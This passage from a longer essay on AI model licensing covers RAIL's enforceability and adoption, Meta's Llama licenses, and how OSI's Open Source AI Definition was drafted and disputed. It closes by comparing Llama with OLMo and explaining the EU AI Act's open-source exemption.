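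The lawyer Kyle Mitchell was more critical. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), he pointed out that the license requires developers to pass on the bans as an "enforceable provision" without making clear who can enforce them. He imagined a company improving a BigScience model and someone using the new version to harass him. He couldn't tell whether he or BigScience could sue, or whether the company had to. He described a stronger license that would make developers enforce the bans and report suspected violations, and would let victims sue. Because Open RAIL-M omits these terms, he wondered whether its drafters mainly wanted to express concern.

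A lawsuit over televisions suggests how victims might get that right. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio TV containing GPL software and sued for the source code as a customer. It relied on contract law, which sometimes lets a person sue over a contract between others. In *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL?* (2024), Villa gave the example of paying a baker to deliver a cake to his mother, who can sue if it never arrives. A California court let the case continue, partly because the GPL promises source code to "any third party". Villa did not apply the ruling to RAIL, and a victim of harassment would probably have a weaker claim, since OpenRAIL-M makes no such clear promise to victims.

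Users can only obey a ban they know about. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced license labels from data sets through models to applications. Licenses written for AI, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has such a license, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a license had dropped the label. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that 0.4% were kept. These figures do not prove that anyone broke the terms, because a programmer may put an MIT license on the application's own code and let users download the model separately. But people who read only the application's license will not learn about the bans.

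### Did RAIL become the most important license?

Villa's forecast covers a period that ends between late 2025 and late 2027. It looked accurate at first. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow, Cambo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 41,700 models on Hugging Face had a RAIL license by January 2024. That was more than had an MIT license, and only the Apache license was more common, with 66,402 models. Licenses with use restrictions had grown from almost nothing to over 20% of licensed models in 18 months.

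RAIL's share then fell, although the number of models with RAIL licenses grew. In their 2025 study, McDuff and colleagues found RAIL licenses on 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 models that had any license, or about 78,000 models. Open source licenses accounted for 61.5%. The real drop in RAIL's share may be larger, because the 2025 figure counts any license with use restrictions as RAIL, including Llama's, which the earlier count listed separately.

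Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, because counting every upload gives a little-used model the same weight as one with millions of users. Permissive licenses covered 61.4% of the 500, including 223 models under Apache. Custom licenses with use restrictions, a group that combines RAIL with the Llama and DeepSeek licenses, covered 17.8%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licenses allowing open use account for a shrinking share of downloads, but the growth is in non-commercial and attribution terms, which are different from bans on harmful uses.

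So far the forecast has failed, since Apache is far ahead and RAIL's share has fallen. Popular models did teach developers about licenses, which was one of Villa's signs, but the forecast failed partly because many of the later ones had permissive terms. Alibaba's Qwen family, mostly under Apache, made up 19.2% of the top 500. RAIL did better on the scale in Villa's 2021 post, which runs from vanishing unnoticed, to starting a discussion, to having an impact at the margins, to changing an industry. RAIL certainly started a discussion, and enough developers adopted it to have an impact at the margins, though nobody has measured how much misuse it prevented.

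McDuff and his co-author Danish Contractor, who both helped create RAIL, see the numbers as proof of demand. They note that developers made hundreds of licenses with their barely advertised tool, and that a French government center prefers models whose licenses forbid unethical use. They accept that restrictions should be optional. They admit that tools for checking whether users obey the terms are "severely lacking", and worry that this will make people cynical about the licenses.

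In 2023, Villa joined McDuff, Contractor and Jenny Lee for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) webinar *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* OSI's summary doesn't attribute views to individual speakers. It mentions an argument for keeping the term "open source" undiluted and calling OpenRAIL-licensed models "responsible source", along with calls for standard terms and better enforcement tools.

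### Regulation and liability

At the 2022 panel, Villa said that people had been developing software without regulation, that machine learning would end that, and that everyone would later think they had been naive. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation disagreed that software had been unregulated, because the group often helps people who can't publish software due to export controls or the ban on breaking copy protection. Walsh added that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation, but requires a government to look for less restrictive options before it bans the publication of code. Regulation has since moved in the direction Villa predicted. Chae and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and a California law now require disclosure of safety risks, mainly for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

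The panelists disagreed most about detailed technical rules. Muñoz Ferrandis expected European standards bodies to publish documents of 200 to 250 pages on what makes an AI system trustworthy. Villa said such a long rulebook would be "sort of the end of open", but that this "might not be a bad thing", because open development might be unable to produce AI that is safe enough to release. Kat Walsh feared that only the largest companies could meet such standards, and wanted the law to regulate what people do with AI instead of how it works inside. Villa answered that society can't judge everything by outcomes. He gave the example of courts, which examine jurors for bias at length before a trial because they can't easily second-guess the verdict. Muñoz Ferrandis thought open source could contribute free software that tests whether a product meets the standards.

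Villa also passed on Muñoz Ferrandis's point that a license can only set guardrails, while a model card, which describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, helps people decide whether the model suits a particular job. Kit Walsh agreed that cards are useful when the developer wants to behave well, but said that requiring them would not be enough. Vendors of DNA analysis software, for instance, had tried to keep their code secret from the defendants it helped convict.

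Later evidence supports Walsh's caution. Almost all of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied had a model card, but only 75% of the cards had safety-specific fields, and many contained vague warnings without test results. Popular models were no better documented than others.

OSI also asked the panel about a copyleft license for medical data sets, which would require anyone who trained on the data to share the result. Villa replied that data rights lack a common legal basis, which already causes trouble for OpenStreetMap. Kit Walsh suggested that the data holder could require each user to sign a contract. A contract would avoid the copyright problem, but it is less convenient than a public license and does not remove the privacy rights of the people whose data is included.

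Villa suggested liability as an alternative to long rulebooks. A developer could release a system without first proving it was trustworthy, but would carry the burden of proof if the system caused harm and someone sued. He said this might be the right approach for now and pointed to two proposals the European Commission had published a few weeks earlier. In the RAIL essay, he warned that such laws would make indemnity clauses more important and recommended the wording in the Eclipse license, which is meant to protect volunteers.

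The Commission withdrew one proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The other became the new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were not careless. This is milder than what Villa described, because injured people must still prove the defect and its link to the harm. A court may presume either one, however, when the technology makes proof too difficult. The directive exempts free and open source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which covers many of the volunteers Villa wanted to protect. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product. In Villa's example, the law would hold the firm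 that sells a diagnostic tool to the hospital responsible for a defect, whatever the model's license bans.

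## Which AI models should be called open source?

European product liability law now exempts noncommercial open source software, so the name "open source" can bring developers legal benefits as well as goodwill. The best-known dispute over the name concerns Llama, Meta's family of language models. When Meta launched Llama 2 in July 2023, it called the model open source and let people download the weights, but under a license Meta had written itself.

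### Meta's Llama licenses

The Llama licenses let most people use, change and redistribute the models without paying. The main exception is for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released a version. They must ask for separate permission, which Meta may refuse for any reason. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Snapchat, one of Meta's competitors, had 750 million. A startup that passes the threshold later can keep using the version it has, because Meta counts users only for that month.

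The license for Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, also forbade using the model or its output to improve other language models. Mitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* compares the two licenses and shows that Meta dropped the ban three months later, in Llama 3.1. Developers may now train other models on Llama's output, but if they distribute a model trained even partly on it, the name must begin with "Llama", which advertises Meta's model.

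The licenses also include an acceptable-use policy, a list of banned uses like the one in a RAIL license. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the license, and the user must then delete the model.

In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave two reasons for rejecting the label. The license's user threshold discriminates against some users, and its acceptable-use policy restricts fields of use. The Open Source Definition forbids both. OSI objected only to Meta calling the license open source, not to Meta limiting its competitors. It argued that nobody can predict which uses will prove valuable, and that Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because its license ruled nothing out. Even a rule that users must follow the law causes trouble, since laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

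The threshold affects only a few companies, so most developers will never notice it. The use policy matters more because it applies to everyone and covers work that may be beneficial, such as critical infrastructure.

OSI repeated its objections a year later in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that newer Llama licenses excluded people in the European Union without explanation. It accused Meta of open-washing, or calling a product open source when its terms do not grant the freedoms the name implies. Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* noted that Meta had also described Llama 2 as "open" and as free for research and commercial use, which are easier to defend than "open source". Meta answered that there is no single definition of open source AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2025 affiliates town hall*.

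Meta's newest models no longer carry the Llama name. In November 2026, Meta launched Muse Ember, a small model for routine agent work, at $0.10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2026). Charging for access does not mean Meta has given up open releases, because companies also sell access to models whose weights they publish.

### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

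The Open Source Initiative could reject Llama as open source using the Open Source Definition alone because the problem was Llama's license. The definition is less help when a company releases only a model's weights, under the Apache license, because in 2022 nobody could say with authority what counts as an AI model's source code.

OSI's answer is the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which it released as version 1.0 on October 28, 2024. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that the Linux Foundation's earlier Model Openness Framework instead grades AI systems in three tiers.

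The text of OSAID, published by the Open Source Initiative, adapts the four freedoms of free software. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer has to release three things:

- Data information, meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must cover all the data, including any that the developer can't share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that others can download or buy, and say where.
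- The complete code for preparing the data, training the system and running it.
- The parameters, such as the model weights.

The Open Source AI Definition sets the same requirements for weights as for a whole system, so a developer who claims to release only "open source weights" must still provide the data information and code. It doesn't specify whether weights need a license. They may be "free by their nature", which leaves open whether copyright protects them, a question Villa raised in 2017.

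### How OSI drafted it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has published a long account of the process, including its mistakes. After the 2022 panels, it proposed a slow consultation ending in 2025, similar to the one that produced version 3 of the GPL. Its partners feared that by then "open source AI" would have lost any clear meaning, or that EU regulators would have defined it themselves. OSI's board set a deadline of October 2024 and required that some existing AI systems meet the definition.

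OSI hired a consulting firm, Do Big Good, which recruited more than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries. Early in 2024, four groups each examined one system (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or the image-processing library OpenCV) and voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. Two of the eight members of the Llama group worked for Meta, and half of the Pythia group worked for EleutherAI, which made Pythia.

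The votes put training code and weights in the "required" category but training data only in "maybe required". OSI admits it drew the line above "maybe" arbitrarily. It wanted to test whether a definition that did not require the data would still exclude models like Llama. Only the Llama group's ballot had an option to vote against a component. OSI did not notice this until September 2024, when it removed those votes and got the same result.

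Volunteers then checked 13 systems against the draft, though most could not find enough documentation to finish. Five systems passed: Pythia, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass under different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. OSI says these results are not certifications and that it will continue to review only legal documents, as it does for software.

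This test had a built-in bias because OSI judged the draft partly by whether it classified well-known models as expected. OSI wanted Pythia, whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States, to qualify as open source, but a rule requiring developers to publish all their data might have excluded it.

OSI's account also lists complaints from some participants that the process was undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased, and from some companies that they had no time to agree on an official position. In *The Missing Third Leg*, Sam transcribed all 18 of OSI's online town halls to support the charge that the process had deliberately left out training data.

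### The dispute over training data

OSAID's critics mainly object that it lets developers describe training data without releasing it. Kühn (2024), writing for the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy, argued that the public must be able to reproduce the scientific process that builds a system, and that OSAID does not ensure this. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued that training data is the source code of a neural network because it programs the model. Bruce Perens, who created the OSD and co-founded OSI, told The New Stack (*The Case Against OSI’s Open Source AI Definition*, 2024) that OSI should have explained how to apply the OSD to AI. He thinks the OSD can cover both the software and the training data, and he called OSAID's result "less than Open Source".

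Suppose a hiring model ranks women below men with the same experience. Without the training data, a user can adjust the weights until the ranking looks fair, but can't search the data for the cause or check what else the model learned from it.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the comparison between training data and source code. People write the Linux kernel, and anyone can rebuild the binary from the source. A model acquires its behavior during training, and even its developers struggle to repeat the process exactly. The FAQ adds that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the data. This is a good argument that people can modify a model without its training data, but a weaker one that they can study it without the data, which the FAQ itself says is important for study.

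OSI's legal argument is stronger. Developers can sometimes lawfully train on data that they can't lawfully publish. Patients, for example, may let a hospital train a model on their records but not publish them. OSI notes in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) that Europe's exception for text and data mining lets developers copy works for training but not redistribute them. Rights also differ between countries. Italy, for instance, controls images of Michelangelo's David that other countries treat as free to use. The copyright expert Felix Reda made a similar case during the drafting, in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. If Villa is right about fair use, American developers have the same problem, because they may train on a book but not republish it. A strict rule would limit open source developers to data that they can pass on, while closed competitors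 could also train on data that they can't share. OSI thinks this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

The FAQ for the Open Source AI Definition divides training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find public data and where to get obtainable data, which may cost money. They may withhold only unshareable data, such as medical records, but must describe it in enough detail that, for example, a hospital could build a data set with the same structure from its own patients' records.

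The text of OSAID is looser than the FAQ, because it asks for a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it. A developer could comply by publishing links, and the FAQ warns that such links can stop working. OSI's 2025 slides are closer to the FAQ and ask for the actual training data set "when legally possible". If OSI put that wording into the definition, it would meet part of the critics' demand without excluding medical AI.

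The niche argument has weakened for language models. By 2025 OSI itself had praised AI2 for training OLMo entirely on open data sets, and EleutherAI for releasing the Common Pile, a large collection of openly licensed text. These examples don't help a hospital that can't release its patient data, but the critics could reply that a system trained on secret data can be useful and lawful without being called open source.

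### Who approves the terms?

Mitchell (2024), in *Open Source When We Say So*, objected instead to OSAID's requirement that developers release each part under "OSI-approved" terms or licenses. The OSD never mentions OSI, and OSI has refused to approve some licenses that met the OSD's criteria because they duplicated popular ones. A license could therefore be open source without OSI's approval. Under OSAID, a developer could release all the data, code and weights under a new license that lets people do anything, and the result would still not be open source AI until OSI approved the license.

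Mitchell had ignored the drafting process and thought the wording might be an accident. He also questioned whether a vague marketing term needs a central authority to rule on its use, and expected companies to keep using it as they liked. The wording seems deliberate, since the FAQ also refers to terms that OSI has approved. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the Apache license, which OSI approved long ago and many already use for weights.

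OSI has since mostly defended the definition rather than changed it. In 2025 Maffulli replied to people who describe openness as a spectrum that open source is a threshold. Linux and the BSD operating systems have very different licenses, but both meet it. OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) makes the same distinction for policymakers. In November 2026 OSI, now led by executive director Duane O'Brien, published *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a report on the first of several meetings about OSAID's future. Version 1.0 was still current on December 1.

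Other groups have not waited for OSI. The Mozilla Foundation endorsed OSAID in 2024, but in August 2026 Mark Surman presented another framework in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. He wrote that people were still debating what meaningful openness requires and who should have a say.

### Villa's rewrite of the older definition

Villa has made no known public statement on the final text of the Open Source AI Definition. His most detailed work on a formal definition is *Refactoring OSD*, which he drafted in 2020 and revised in 2021 as a rewrite of the Open Source Definition.

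Villa had already helped to refactor the Open Knowledge Definition, a similar standard for data and content. Refactoring is a programming term for reorganizing code without changing what it does. Villa wanted to show that the OSD could also be easier to understand and use, and he numbered his draft 1.99 because he did not intend to change the rules.

One of Villa's complaints was that the Open Source Definition (OSD) confuses the question of whether a program is open source with the question of whether a license is. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) inherited this confusion from Debian, a Linux distribution whose developers had to answer both questions at once. Villa's draft defines open source software in one section and open source licenses in another, so a program with an approved license but no available source code would clearly not qualify as open source software.

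He also sorted the rules for licenses into permissions that a license must grant, restrictions that it must not contain, and conditions that it may impose. The OSD only implies that a license must allow people to use the software, so he stated that requirement directly. The OSD also does not mention many conditions that approved licenses contain, including copyleft and clauses that withdraw permission from people who sue over patents. Villa listed these conditions because he thought a list would help reviewers judge unusual licenses in the future.

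Villa moved most examples to an FAQ, including the one that says a license may not exclude businesses. He denied that this was a trick to allow such licenses. He left several disputed questions unresolved, such as who should get the benefit of the doubt when OSI reviews a new license.

Villa's draft revision of the Open Source Definition (OSD) keeps both rules that OSI later used to reject Llama as open source. This doesn't show whether Villa himself would call Llama open source, because he was trying to preserve the OSD's meaning and said he was not endorsing any of the proposals to change it. He had no time or motivation to take the draft through OSI himself, and OSI's *The Open Source Definition* still has the old structure and examples.

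AI changed the problem of defining "source code." In 2021 Villa suspected that programmers understood the term so well that the OSD could drop its definition. OSI then spent two years working out the equivalent for an AI system.

### Llama and OLMo by Villa's values

Judging a model by Villa's open(ish) values requires more than checking its license. Those values can be applied to Llama 3.1 and to OLMo, which passed OSI's test. The judgments in this comparison are not Villa's.

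OLMo offers easier entry than Llama because a student can study and improve its training data, while Meta has not released Llama's. Anyone can download and adjust either model, and both come in versions small enough for a single good computer. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the full training of either model.

Neither Llama nor OLMo does well on governance, because Meta and AI2 each decide what goes into the next version. OLMo's Apache license meets Villa's minimum, the right to fork. Most people can fork Llama too, but their versions remain subject to Meta's use policy.

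OLMo is much more legible. AI2's OLMoTrace tool matches passages in the model's output with identical passages in its training data. AI2 can offer this tool to the public because it can show people the data.

Llama could score better on ethical outcomes, since its license bans harmful uses and OLMo's does not. But Villa expects such bans to do little to stop people who intend harm, so this advantage is small.

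The question about power is harder. Meta's user threshold restricts only very large companies, which someone worried about concentration might welcome. But it also protects Meta, itself a very large company, from its closest competitors, and the naming rule spreads Meta's brand. OLMo's license gives AI2, a nonprofit, no such control.

OLMo does better overall, as it does under OSAID, but applying Villa's values also reveals a weakness in governance that OSAID does not measure. The European Open Source AI Index compares degrees of openness more systematically, grading models on 14 dimensions of availability, documentation and access.

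### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

EU legislators wanted to treat open source AI differently in the AI Act but struggled to define it, according to OSI's 2025 report.

The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts a developer from both duties if the license lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. An exempt developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining, and must publish a summary of the training content. Models with "systemic risk" do not qualify for the exemption. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

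A separate exemption covers finished AI systems released under open source licenses. It does not apply to high-risk systems, prohibited practices, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which model licenses qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. A license fails if it allows only research or noncommercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. Developers who charge for the model also lose the exemption. Llama's threshold of 700 million users therefore disqualifies it. The largest Llama 3.1 model would also exceed the computing limit, since Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it.

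The Commission and OSI thus agree about Llama, but the act requires less than OSAID does. A developer can publish weights under the Apache license, withhold the training code, and still get the exemption. The summary of training content that the act requires is also much less demanding than OSAID's data information, which must enable a skilled person to build an equivalent system. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The exemption encourages companies to remove user thresholds from their licenses, but gives them little reason to release the training code and data that OSI and its critics have been arguing about.
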